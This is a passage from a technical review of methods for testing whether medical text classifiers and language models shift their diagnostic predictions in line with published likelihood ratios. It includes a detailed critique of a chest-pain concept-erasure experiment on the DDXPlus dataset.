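He and colleagues instead propose TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis group. This removes only the information in the image about the tube that can't be predicted from the diagnosis. Linear detection of collapsed lungs recovered to 0.865, while detection of the tube within groups stayed about the same, at 0.767. For symptoms, this would mean erasing chest pain separately among patients with and without breathlessness, which fits the direct effect better than erasing it across all notes.

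This approach has the usual problem of small strata. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

### Checks on the forgetting

An investigator can run most of the following checks without knowing the true effect:

- Train a fresh detector for the symptom on the altered representation. The head used during training may have failed only because the encoder adapted to it. Feder and colleagues' fresh detectors did only slightly better than chance for gender and adjectives, but found more of race and topics. The detector should include a nonlinear version, and the investigator should score it on new notes. After LEACE, a linear detector is at chance on the fitting data by construction, so that result proves nothing.

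- Look for the symptom within groups that share the control concepts. Overall chance performance is the wrong target when a control is correlated with the symptom. In the breathlessness example, breathlessness alone identifies chest pain correctly in 160 of 200 notes, so a representation that preserves it should allow about 80% accuracy. Among breathless notes, a detector should do no better than the 75% it would get by always answering "chest pain".

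- Check that the control concepts are intact. Feder and colleagues lost between 2 and 10 percentage points of accuracy on theirs, which they considered very small. A loss of 10 points on breathlessness could still matter if the disease classifier relies on it heavily. It is also worth testing symptoms that were not controls, because nothing in the training protected them.

- Repeat the extra training without the forgetting. The altered encoder has seen more text than the original, and that alone can shift predictions. Feder and colleagues trained such a model and defined the matching version of TReATE, but they don't report its value. If extra training on its own shifts predictions by 0.08, a TReATE of 0.10 for chest pain is weak evidence that the classifier uses the symptom.

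- Erase something irrelevant of the same size. Random directions served this purpose in the LLaMA test. Unintended effects are common: Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, regenerated texts from altered language models while keeping the random draws behind the original wording, and found that edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated passages.

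- Train each model several times from different random starting points. Feder and colleagues list a single random seed, and their confidence intervals reflect variation between texts, not between training runs. The spread between repeated runs of the ordinary classifier shows how large a TReATE can arise by chance.

- Give the forgetting classifier pairs of edited notes that differ only in chest pain. If the forgetting worked, the two predictions should be nearly identical. Running the same pairs through the ordinary classifier also gives a direct estimate of the effect to compare with TReATE. A few hundred carefully edited pairs would be enough to reveal a serious disagreement, even when editing the whole collection would be impractical.

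## Turning medical knowledge into an expected shift

Editing, matching and forgetting all estimate how much a prediction shifts. To judge whether that shift agrees with medical knowledge, an investigator needs an expected shift, with a direction for each disease and, if possible, a size. The usual measure of size in medicine is the likelihood ratio, which researchers calculate from how often a finding occurs in patients with and without a disease.

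### From likelihood ratios to probabilities

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who lack the finding. They give two likelihood ratios, one for when the finding is present and one for when it is absent:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Bayes' theorem then gives the new probability through the odds:

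odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a finding occurs in 60% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. LR+ is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the finding raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability from 10% to 25%. LR− is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so a patient without the finding has a 5.3% probability of disease.

The right ratio for a test depends on how the investigator edits the text. Adding the finding to a note that doesn't mention it should multiply the odds by about LR+, if the omission carries no information. Changing a denial of the finding into a mention of it should multiply the odds by LR+ / LR−, the diagnostic odds ratio, which is 6 in this example.

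Confusing the two can reverse the conclusion about a classifier. *Diagnostic Performance of a Mnemonic for Warning Symptoms* gives chest pain an LR+ of 1.54 and an LR− of 0.21 for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart muscle that includes heart attack. Chest pain was present in 92% of patients with the syndrome but also in 59% of those without, so its absence is much more informative than its presence. The earlier classifier gave a disease a probability of 0.30 when chest pain was reported, 0.15 when it was not mentioned and 0.08 when it was denied. If the disease were acute coronary syndrome, reporting chest pain would multiply the odds by 2.4 compared with not mentioning it, which is too strong a reaction given the LR+ of 1.54, and by 4.9 compared with denying it, which is too weak given the published odds ratio of 7.4.

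### Published ratios for chest pain features

*Diagnostic accuracy of signs and symptoms in acute coronary syndrome* (Raat, Nees and Vaes, 2024) combined 24 studies covering 72,992 patients with a suspected heart attack or acute coronary syndrome. The table shows some of its likelihood ratios for when a feature is present, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Heart attack | Acute coronary syndrome |
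|---|---|---|
| Pain spreading to the right arm | 3.95 (1.67–7.53) | 2.93 (0.72–7.38) |
| Sweating | 3.57 (1.75–6.90) | 1.46 (1.28–1.67) |
| Pain spreading to both arms | 2.66 (1.52–4.31) | Not reported |
| Pain spreading to the left arm | 1.49 (0.72–2.54) | 1.33 (1.22–1.44) |
| Oppressive pain | 1.39 (1.30–1.49) | 1.28 (1.06–1.61) |
| Pain in the upper abdomen | 0.73 (0.48–1.07) | 1.38 (0.43–3.54) |
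| Chest wall tender to touch | 0.39 (0.20–0.68) | 0.24 (0.10–0.51) |

Some of these values are surprisingly small. Oppressive pain is a textbook sign of a heart attack, but it should raise a 10% probability only to 13%. A classifier that raised it to 60% would be making far too large a change, though many readers would find it sensible. For pain spreading to the left arm, the interval for heart attack includes 1, so the evidence doesn't show whether this symptom should raise or lower the probability.

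The expected shift also depends on the choice of disease. Sweating has a ratio of 3.57 for heart attack but only 1.46 for the broader syndrome. If sweating multiplied a classifier's odds by 1.5, that shift would be about right for a label that meant the syndrome but much too small for one that meant heart attack.

The same likelihood ratio changes the probability by very different amounts depending on the prior, the probability before the finding is known. In the studies that Raat and colleagues combined, the share of patients with a heart attack ranged from 0.85% to 36%. Sweating would raise the lower figure to 3% and the higher one to 67%. An investigator can avoid a mismatched prior by starting from the classifier's own prediction for the version of the text without the symptom.

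Ratios can also change between groups of patients. Dezman, Mattu and Body (2017), in *Utility of the History and Physical Examination*, describe one emergency department study in which pain brought on by exertion multiplied the odds of acute coronary syndrome by 2.4. In a study of 12 departments in the Asia-Pacific region, such pain multiplied the odds by 0.41 among Chinese patients. Dezman, Mattu and Body also report that chest pain was associated with the syndrome in patients under 70 but not significantly in older ones. An expected shift should therefore be estimated from patients similar to those in the notes.

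### Rival diseases

"Patients without the disease" are patients who have something else, and what they have affects the ratio. For a classifier with a fixed list on which each patient has one disease, Bayes' theorem gives

P(disease k | finding) = P(finding | disease k) × P(disease k) / [sum of the same product over all diseases]

Suppose that chest pain occurs in 60% of patients with heart disease, 10% with bronchitis and 40% with reflux. Two clinics see these diseases in different proportions:

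| Disease | Clinic A, before | Clinic A, with chest pain | Clinic B, before | Clinic B, with chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10% | 25% | 10% | 18% |
| Bronchitis | 60% | 25% | 30% | 9% |
| Reflux | 30% | 50% | 60% | 73% |

Heart disease is equally common in both clinics and causes chest pain equally often. The likelihood ratio of chest pain for heart disease is 3 in clinic A but 2 in clinic B, because more of clinic B's patients without heart disease have reflux, which also causes chest pain.

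The mix of diseases among the patients can even change the direction of the expected shift. A finding raises a disease's probability only if it is more common in patients with that disease than among all patients. If 80% of patients had pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, and 90% of those had chest pain, while heart disease and reflux made up 10% each, then chest pain should lower the probability of heart disease from 10% to 7%. Knowing that chest pain is a sign of heart disease is therefore not enough to predict a positive shift. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of how language models gather clinical evidence, collects probabilities over a fixed list of diseases plus an "OTHER" category. A model can assign probability to "OTHER" when the true disease is not on the list, an option Ahmed's classifier did not have for eczema.

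### When findings overlap

Co-occurring symptoms complicate the expected shift as well as the measured one. Suppose two findings each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it, their ratios multiply to 9, and together they raise a 10% probability of disease to 50%. But if the findings tend to appear together, their joint ratio could be only 4, which would raise the probability to about 31%.

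The next table gives one set of frequencies that produces this result. Each finding still occurs in 60% of patients with the disease and 20% of patients without it.

| Findings | With the disease | Without the disease | Ratio | Probability | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% | 50% |
| Only A | 20% | 10% | 2 | 18% | 14% |
| Only B | 20% | 10% | 2 | 18% | 14% |
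| Neither | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 3% | 3% |

When A is present and B is unknown, the probability is 25%. Learning that B is also present adds only six points, because A already provides much of the same evidence. Changing B from absent to present multiplies the odds by 2 in a note that records A as present and by 7 in a note that records A as absent. A study of B alone would give a factor of 6.

This affects which measurement an investigator can compare with a published ratio. A perfect classifier, which gives exactly the probabilities in the table, has a CONEXP for finding A of 25% − 5.3% = 19.7 points. Its direct effect is 12.6 points when B is present and 15.1 when B is absent. A ratio from a study of one finding matches CONEXP, so comparing that ratio with the direct effect would make a perfect classifier appear wrong. But comparing it with CONEXP could let a classifier pass even if it responds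 only to B, as in the breathlessness example.

Testing a direct effect requires the ratio among patients whose other findings are the same. Adjusted odds ratios, which researchers estimate by analysing several findings together, come closer to this. In an 893-patient study that Dezman and colleagues review, pain spreading to both arms had an odds ratio of 4.9 for heart attack, but the confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 19.4.

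Joint ratios are often unavailable. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes this problem for pairs of tests that researchers have evaluated only separately, where the simplest approach is to assume independence. The separate figures only loosely limit the joint ratio. In the example, both findings could occur together in 20% to 60% of patients with the disease and in 0% to 20% of the others. The joint ratio could therefore be as low as 1, meaning the pair provides no evidence, or arbitrarily high.

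Two of the chest pain features overlap, because a patient whose pain spreads to both arms also has pain in the right arm. Multiplying their likelihood ratios (3.95 for the right arm and 2.66 for both arms) would raise a 10% probability of heart attack to 54%, while the ratio for both arms alone raises it to 23%.

*A Causal Bayesian Model for the Diagnosis of Appendicitis* (Schwartz, Baron and Clarke, 2013, though it dates from the 1980s) handles overlap between symptoms by modelling the bodily state that links them to the disease. Appendicitis can disturb the gut, which can cause both nausea and loss of appetite. If the disturbance occurs in half of cases and then causes each symptom 80% of the time, the two symptoms occur together in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32% of cases. Treating the symptoms as independent would give (0.5 × 0.8)² = 16%. The model also makes symptom frequencies depend on the hours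 since the illness began, because diseases that resemble appendicitis produce the same symptoms at different times.

The overlap between symptoms can also differ between diseases. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of knee pain, swelling and redness, which are all signs of an inflamed joint in arthritis. A slipped disc in the lower back can cause knee pain without the swelling or redness.

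A cruder correction is to weaken every ratio. *BayesPath* (2026), a system for reading pathology slides, notes that such "tempered" updates reduce overcounting when observations are correlated. In the two-finding example, raising each ratio to the power 0.63 lowers the joint ratio to the correct value of 4. But it also lowers the ratio for a single finding from 3 to 2, which makes the expected shift too small for notes where only one finding is known.

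### Sources of medical knowledge

Diagnostic accuracy studies are the best source for the size of an expected shift, because they are based on patient counts and report uncertainty. They cover few findings and usually one disease at a time. Their patients are also a selected group. For example, the ratio for sweating comes from people with suspected heart trouble, so it shouldn't be applied to a note about a rash. Only two of the 24 studies that Raat and colleagues combined took place in family practice.

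Textbooks and reference works cover far more diseases, but they mostly give lists of causes or typical cases, which at best support the direction of an expected shift, not its size. The lists are also incomplete. *Identifying symptom etiologies using syntactic patterns and large language models* (Taub-Tabib, Shamay and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard clinical reference with causes of chest pain extracted from research papers and from GPT-4. The paper's percentages imply that the reference listed 61 of the 194 causes that had support. Many of the others were rare, such as mushroom poisoning. An investigator therefore shouldn't treat a disease's absence from a list as evidence that the symptom should leave the disease's probability unchanged.

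Clinicians can rate pairs that no study has measured, but their ratings follow the published evidence only loosely. In *Correlation between clinicians-assigned weights to findings and their diagnostic odd ratio* (Soltani, Saeidifard and colleagues, 2016), 75 physicians ranked 18 findings by how strongly they indicate heart failure. The ranking correlated with published odds ratios at 0.64. Within the groups of history, examination and X-ray findings, the correlations were between 0.18 and 0.34 and not significant. However, each group had only five to seven findings, so even a fairly strong correlation could have missed significance.

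Part of the disagreement may come from using the odds ratio as the measure. Physicians ranked fluid in the air sacs of the lungs first, while its odds ratio put it eighth. The finding has an LR+ of 6, but only 6% of heart failure patients in the source data had it, so its absence is almost uninformative, which keeps its odds ratio low. The physicians may have been thinking only about patients who have the finding.

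Raters can also judge combinations of findings. Liao and colleagues asked five reviewers about suspicious combinations. The reviewers did not know which model each combination came from, and they agreed unanimously on 77% of the items. Such ratings show whether a response is reasonable, but not how large it should be.

### Tables and graphs mined from records

Hospital records cover many diseases and cost little to use. Columbia University's *Disease-Symptom Knowledge Database* lists symptoms for 150 common diseases, using discharge summaries of patients admitted to New York Presbyterian Hospital in 2004. The language-processing program MedLEE found the diseases and symptoms in each summary and converted them to standard codes. Statistical methods then used their frequencies and co-occurrences to rank each disease's symptoms by strength of association. The table lists the symptoms in this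 order but omits the strengths themselves.

*Characterizing environmental and phenotypic associations using information theory and electronic health records* (Wang, Hripcsak and Friedman, 2009), a follow-up study of the same hospital's 2004 summaries, shows how such a method works. The researchers removed negated findings, family history and past events. They counted a disease and a symptom as co-occurring if both remained in the same summary, and used a chi-square test to decide which pairs to keep. A chi-square statistic depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the link. Doubling every count doubles the statistic but leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged.

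In the Columbia table, chest pain ranks first for coronary heart disease and heart attack, as expected. It also ranks first for high blood pressure and fourth for diabetes, and it appears in the list for cellulitis, a skin infection. Patients with high blood pressure or diabetes often have heart disease too, and the table doesn't separate the symptoms of those conditions from the symptoms of heart disease.

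Wang and colleagues tried to identify such indirect links with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It was 0.131 for diabetes and chest pain, 0.435 for diabetes and heart failure, and 0.184 for heart failure and chest pain. Because the link between diabetes and chest pain was the weakest of the three, they classified it as indirect, running through heart failure. They warn that this rule doesn't prove there is no direct link. A classifier that raised its predicted probability of diabetes whenever a note mentioned chest pain would agree with the Columbia table because of the confounding that the test is meant to detect.

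Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*, built a graph linking 156 diseases to 491 symptoms from 273,174 emergency department visits. One of their methods, naive Bayes, scores each link by

ln P(symptom | disease) − ln P(symptom | no disease)

which is the logarithm of LR+ in the records, with all the effects of co-occurring diseases included. Another method, noisy OR, considers all of a patient's diseases together:

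P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − leak) × [product of the failure probabilities of the diseases present]

The leak is the chance that the symptom appears without any of the listed diseases, and a disease's failure probability is the chance that it doesn't produce the symptom. Suppose the leak is 5% and the failure probability is 40% for heart failure and 100% for diabetes. A patient with both diseases then has a 62% chance of breathlessness, which comes entirely from heart failure and the leak. Noisy OR can therefore learn that diabetes adds nothing, even if many patients with diabetes are breathless. It also agreed more closely than naive Bayes with a graph that Google's medical experts had curated, scoring 0.34 against 0.25 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

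*Robustly Extracting Medical Knowledge from EHRs* (Chen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) compared the 50 diseases that the noisy OR graph captured best with the 50 it captured worst. Patients had unusually many other diseases for nine of the best 50 (18%) and 16 of the worst 50 (32%). Patients with obesity averaged 4.3 recorded diseases, against 3.0 overall, and the graph's F1 score for obesity was only 0.11. The difference between the two groups could be partly chance, but it is plausible that the additional diseases made the graph less accurate, because it is hard to tell which of a patient's several diseases caused a symptom.

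More text did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues used 7.4 million notes from nearly all of the same patients, naive Bayes scored 0.227 when it treated each note separately and 0.184 when each patient's notes were merged. Merging puts symptoms next to diseases from different years. Noisy OR stayed near 0.31, and methods based on the do-operator did no better than noisy OR on the emergency visits.

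A table of mined associations can share the classifier's confounding, especially if both come from similar records. Text written outside hospitals may contain similar patterns. The ranker in *Counting Clues* uses only how often diagnoses and clinical concepts occur together in large collections of general text, yet it can match a language model at choosing the diagnosis in exam questions. Mined associations are useful for finding links to investigate, but a classifier's agreement with them is weak evidence that it has learned medicine rather than patterns in the records.

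### Direction, rank and size

An investigator can score agreement between measured and expected shifts at three levels of strictness. The direction score is the share of symptom–disease pairs whose measured shift has the expected sign. The rank score is the correlation between the rankings of the measured and expected shifts. The size score compares the values of the shifts, preferably in log-odds, where each expected shift is the logarithm of the appropriate likelihood ratio.

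The table compares two invented classifiers with the published ratios for heart attack. Each entry is the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds.

| Feature | Published | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain spreading to the right arm | 3.95 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Sweating | 3.57 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Pain spreading to both arms | 2.66 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Oppressive pain | 1.39 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
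| Chest wall tender to touch | 0.39 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Correct direction | | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Typical error in size | | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 2.2 |

Both classifiers get every direction right, but classifier B responds most strongly to oppressive pain, one of the weakest signs, and its rank correlation is zero. Checking only direction misses errors in size. And if every finding on the list should raise the probability of heart attack, a classifier that raises it for any symptom would pass. The list should therefore include findings that should lower the probability and findings that should barely change it.

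Classifier A has a perfect rank correlation, but its log-odds shift only about half as far as they should. For a patient with a 10% probability of heart attack, sweating would raise its prediction to 17% instead of 28%. Rank correlation does not penalize this uniform underreaction, and it works with sources that give only an order, such as the Columbia table. Some errors in the expected values do not affect it either. Schwartz and colleagues cite simulations in which assuming independent symptoms left the order of the diseases unchanged but made probabilities above 50% too high and those below 50% too low.

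Checking the size of the shift is the strictest test, but it is only as reliable as the published ratio. For sweating and heart attack, any factor between 1.75 and 6.9 is within the confidence interval, so a classifier that shifts by a factor of 2.0 hasn't clearly failed.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) sets out a similar progression for human graders of language models. A model scores 1 out of 5 if it revises its diagnosis in the wrong direction, and 3 if it gets the direction right but neglects the prior or the strength of the evidence. To score 5, it must account for both and avoid counting related findings twice.

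### How language models update

A language model that writes a diagnosis doesn't automatically provide a probability to score. The probability it assigns to the next word is not the probability of the disease, as *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* points out. One can instead ask the model to state probabilities, but its answers may be unstable. *From Hindsight to Foresight* checks their stability by repeating the question, rewording it, reordering the list of diseases and changing its contents.

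Real models can also get the order of shifts right but their size wrong. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem, but that every model tested changed them less than the theorem required. These models resemble classifier A. The study covers general propositions, not diagnoses.

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave intensive care records to Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and asked for the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then made the breathing measurements better or worse to see how the estimate changed. It rose in at least 97% of cases when the measurements worsened and fell in at least 87% when they improved. But strong worsening raised the estimate by 45 points on average, while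 equally strong improvement lowered it by only 26. Some of that gap remained after they adjusted for how far each estimate could rise or fall.

On the original records, the same model scored 0.545 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance. A model can therefore shift in the expected direction nearly every time and still make almost useless predictions.

Zeng and Zhang also changed the earlier risk estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90% without changing the current measurements. The model's new estimate rose by 26 points. They regard this as harmful dependence on the model's previous answer. How much influence a prior should have depends on whether it contains information missing from the current measurements. A true prior of 90% should matter a great deal, but an earlier guess by the same model may deserve little weight.

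Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, used a clinical scoring rule as the standard. The revised Geneva score adds points for findings such as a fast heart rate or coughing up blood, and sorts patients into low, intermediate and high probability of a blood clot in the lungs. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the published points for every finding in all 20 attempts. But when it classified all 384 possible patients without being told to use the score, it often chose a different category from the score's. The two agreed for only 41.7% of patients when the prompt stated each finding as present or absent, and for 62.6% when it listed only the findings that were present. A model's ability to recite medical knowledge is therefore poor evidence that its predictions follow that knowledge.

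They also ran a direction test that needs no likelihood ratios. Every finding in the score adds points, so adding a finding should never lower a patient's category. The model broke this rule in 2% to 3% of comparisons. Some of these violations were probably random, because repeating the same question changed the model's category for about a quarter of patients.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

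An investigator who makes these choices after seeing the results can pick the ones that show agreement. The expected ratio for sweating can be 3.57 or 1.46, the edit can delete the symptom or deny it, and the score can compare direction, rank or size. An informal comparison, such as the one in Romanus and colleagues' chest pain study, doesn't fix any of these choices in advance.

A classifier that responds at random to five features has a 19% chance of getting the direction right for at least four of them. If the investigator can choose the best of three unrelated sets of five features, the chance rises to 46%.

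Before running the classifier, the investigator should therefore write down the symptom–disease pairs, the source and value of each expected shift, the edit, the score and the result that would count as failure. Raat and colleagues registered their protocol before extracting any data. Ideas added later can still be useful if the report identifies them as later additions. Heston and Hwang wrote their second prompt after seeing the results of the first, and they label the comparison between the two exploratory.

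## The chest pain experiment, read closely

In March 2025, Romanus and colleagues tested how chest pain affects a classifier's predictions. They used both CONEXP, which compares texts with and without the symptom, and TReATE, which compares against a model trained to forget the symptom. Their texts came from DDXPlus, a public dataset of invented patients. Its makers described how they generated it, so readers can check the published results against the data more closely than they could with hospital notes.

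### How DDXPlus generates a patient

Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *DDXPlus*, generated about 1.3 million patients from a private medical knowledge base that draws on more than 20,000 papers. They kept 49 diseases related to coughs, sore throats and breathing problems, with 110 symptoms and 113 items of medical history. For each patient, their program does the following:

1. It draws an age and sex from census figures for New York State, and sometimes a recent trip abroad.
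2. It draws a disease according to how often new cases occur in people of that age, sex and region.
3. It draws symptoms and history items according to how common each is in that disease.
4. It gives all of them to a commercial rule-based diagnostic system, which returns a differential, a list of possible diseases with probabilities that sum to one.

In step 2, Fansi Tchango and colleagues raised very low disease rates to 10% and capped high ones at 100%, so that a few common illnesses would not dominate the dataset. Rare diseases are therefore far more common in DDXPlus than in real life, so the expected shift for a classifier trained on it should be calculated from the dataset's own frequencies.

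Step 3 treats most symptoms as independent among patients with the same disease, age and sex. The main exceptions are follow-up items, such as the location and intensity of a pain, which appear only if the patient has pain. Chest pain and breathlessness still occur together across the whole dataset because some diseases cause both. The earlier breathlessness example has the same structure.

The differential can rank the patient's actual disease low. One sample patient, a 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung, has chest pain even at rest and symptoms that get worse with exertion. Her differential starts with unstable angina (0.262), stable angina (0.201) and heart attack (0.160), and the collapsed lung comes last at 0.060. Across the dataset, the actual disease ranks first for just over 70% of patients.

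### The two classifiers

Romanus and colleagues converted the records to dialogue and flagged chest pain by searching for key words such as "chest". DDXPlus has no general item for chest pain. It records whether the patient has pain and then up to five locations. Possible locations include "upper chest", "posterior chest wall" and "breast". The search would count pain in the back of the chest wall but miss a patient whose only recorded locations were on the breast.

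To make BERT forget the flag, Romanus and colleagues trained it on 65,000 texts using the gradient reversal described earlier, with a reversal factor of 6. They then froze the encoder and trained a single linear layer to predict disease probabilities from its summary vector. The comparison model was "a regular BERT" trained to predict the disease distribution without the forgetting task. They ran both models on 15,000 test cases.

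The target was apparently the differential, because they describe it as concentrated on a few of the 49 diseases, which is why they chose sparsemax over softmax. If z_k is the score of disease k, sparsemax gives

P(disease k) = max(z_k − t, 0)

where the threshold t is whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. For scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.2, the threshold is 1.25 and the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give 0.56, 0.34 and 0.09. With sparsemax, a disease well below the threshold stays at exactly zero even if its score changes, so a shift of zero doesn't prove that the symptom has no influence on the score.

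### The published results

Romanus and colleagues list the five largest and five smallest TReATE values:

| Largest | TReATE | Smallest | TReATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 0.2708 | Laryngospasm | 0.0056 |
| Anaemia | 0.2076 | Croup | 0.0037 |
| PSVT | 0.1339 | Viral pharyngitis | 0.0035 |
| Myasthenia gravis | 0.1214 | Cluster headache | 0.0017 |
| Acute dystonic reactions | 0.0693 | Bronchiolitis | 0.0001 |

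PSVT is a sudden episode of very fast heartbeat, and acute dystonic reactions are muscle spasms, usually caused by a drug. For CONEXP, they list five diseases:

| Disease | CONEXP |
|---|---|
| Bronchitis | +0.082 |
| PSVT | +0.079 |
| Myocarditis (inflamed heart muscle) | +0.063 |
| Allergic sinusitis | −0.022 |
| Acute laryngitis | −0.0256 |

They interpret the large TReATE values for bronchitis and anaemia as signs that the model associates chest pain with these diseases. They suggest this may reflect medical reality, since chest symptoms often accompany respiratory and circulatory illness. They think the value for myasthenia gravis, a disease of muscle weakness, may reveal a less obvious relationship the model has learned. They say CONEXP largely agrees with medical intuition, but consider TReATE the more robust causal measure.

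They also caution that the causal claims are weaker if the model forgot chest pain only partly, and that isolating one symptom may oversimplify how doctors reach a diagnosis, because symptoms often occur together. They suggest that future work control for sets of confounding variables. They left a control concept out of their own experiment for simplicity, so nothing in the training kept the model from forgetting breathlessness or cough along with the pain.

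### Did the model forget chest pain?

The evidence for forgetting is the loss (error) of the chest pain detection head, which fell from 0.627 to 0.53 during training. Romanus and colleagues conclude that the head did not improve at its task, although a falling loss normally means improvement.

Whether 0.53 is good or bad depends on how many texts carry the flag. A head that ignored the text and always gave the flag's true frequency p as its answer would have a loss of

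−p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

The chance-level loss is 0.33 if 10% of the texts are flagged, 0.53 if 22% are, and 0.69 if half are. A final loss of 0.53 is chance level only if the share is about 22%. If half the texts are flagged, 0.53 is better than chance, and the head could still partly detect chest pain. Romanus and colleagues don't report the share. A figure near 22% is plausible, because many DDXPlus patients have colds, sore throats or headaches without chest pain. Even if the head is at chance level, a new detector trained on the frozen encoder might detect chest pain.

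The combined loss for BERT's two usual language tasks fell from 9.4 to 0.117. The final loss is probably so low because dialogue made from a fixed set of items is repetitive. A model that fills in hidden words this well can presumably often fill in "chest", so its vectors for individual words probably still contain the location of the pain. The summary vector that the disease layer uses may not contain it, but testing that would require a detector.

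Romanus and colleagues also point to the forgetting classifier's loss on its diagnostic task, which fell to 0.11 with sparsemax. They argue that because this isn't close to zero, leaving out chest pain must have changed the disease distribution. But a classifier can have a loss of 0.11 just because it is imperfect, and they don't report the ordinary classifier's loss for comparison.

### Missing signs and very large shifts

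The ten published TReATE values are much more likely to be absolute values, as in the formula of Feder and colleagues, than signed ones. All ten are positive, which would be a strange coincidence if they were signed. They also add up to 0.82, so the 39 unlisted diseases would have to lose 0.82 between them, which is possible even with none moving by more than 0.0693. If the values are absolute, the table doesn't show whether forgetting chest pain made bronchitis more or less likely.

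The absolute values also imply a minimum for the total shift. The probability of each unlisted disease must have changed by at least 0.0056, the largest of the five smallest values, so the sum over all 49 diseases is at least 0.82 + 39 × 0.0056 = 1.04. Half of that sum is the total variation distance, so on average the two classifiers place at least 52% of the probability on different diseases, which is a very large change to attribute to one symptom.

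CONEXP gives an idea of what a clean result might look like. Suppose that 22% of the texts mention chest pain, and that forgetting it only removes the 0.082 difference in bronchitis between the two groups. Each text's prediction then moves to the overall average, and the average absolute change is

2 × 0.22 × 0.78 × 0.082 = 0.028

The reported value is almost ten times as large. A real effect could exceed the smaller figure if co-occurring symptoms partly hid it in CONEXP, but a factor of ten needs some other explanation.

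The shifts are also too large given how common the diseases are. An equal share among the 49 diseases would be 2%. In a sample of 100 DDXPlus records, the differentials assign bronchitis an average probability of about 9%, anaemia about 5% and myasthenia gravis about 3%. If TReATE is the difference between two average predictions, one classifier must assign bronchitis an average of at least 27%, three times its share in the sample. If TReATE is the average of absolute changes in individual texts, the minimum is 13.5%. Either way, at least one classifier seems to predict bronchitis much too often.

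Differences in training could cause this. The forgetting classifier is a linear layer on a frozen encoder. Romanus and colleagues don't say whether they also froze the regular BERT, or whether they gave it the same extra training on DDXPlus dialogue. If they trained all of its weights for diagnosis, the regular BERT had a large advantage unrelated to chest pain. They report no accuracy for either classifier. For comparison, all four classifiers that Sadi and colleagues trained to predict which diseases belong in the differential had F1 scores above 97%.

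### Which symptom do the shifts follow?

The sample patients in the DDXPlus paper suggest another explanation for the five largest shifts. The next table groups eleven of these patients by whether they have pain in the chest, breathlessness or a cough, and counts how many of their differentials include certain diseases.

| Symptoms | Patients | Bronchitis in differential | Myasthenia gravis or dystonic reactions in differential |
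|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chest pain and breathlessness | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Chest pain, breathlessness and cough | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cough only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| None of these | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In these cases, bronchitis appears when the patient has a cough, and the two muscle disorders appear when the patient is breathless. (One of the breathless patients coughs up blood, which DDXPlus records separately from a cough.) None of the three appears when the patient has only chest pain. The DDXPlus documentation supports this for myasthenia gravis, whose symptom list includes breathlessness but not the general pain question, so the program never gives myasthenia gravis patients a pain location.

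If training the encoder to forget chest pain also damaged its representations of cough and breathlessness, predictions would change for diseases like bronchitis, myasthenia gravis and dystonic reactions. Control concepts are meant to prevent this damage. Eleven cases can't prove that it happened, and differences in training could have produced the same list. But damage to those representations is at least as plausible as a hidden relationship between chest pain and myasthenia gravis.

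A classifier could also be right to respond to chest pain when predicting myasthenia gravis. Patients with the disease never have chest pain in DDXPlus, so a mention of it should lower the probability. The table doesn't show whether it did, because it lists shifts without plus or minus signs. But if the classifier gave the disease its usual probability of about 3%, a correct reduction couldn't explain a shift of 0.12, because the probability could fall by only about 0.03.

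The sample patients also give a reason to check CONEXP. Bronchitis averages about 1% in the differentials of the six patients with chest pain and 13% in those of the five without, whereas the published CONEXP is positive, at +0.082. Eleven patients are far too few to show which direction is right for the whole dataset, but comparing the average differentials of flagged and unflagged records would show it without training a model. If bronchitis were less likely in the flagged records, the classifier's positive CONEXP would be an error, even though it seems medically reasonable.

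### The missing heart diseases

Stable angina, unstable angina, heart attack and pericarditis are among the 49 diseases, and a doctor would expect chest pain to affect how likely they are. In DDXPlus, the sample patient with pericarditis has pain in the upper chest, and the heart diagnoses rank highest in the differential for the woman with the collapsed lung. None of the four diseases appears in either results table.

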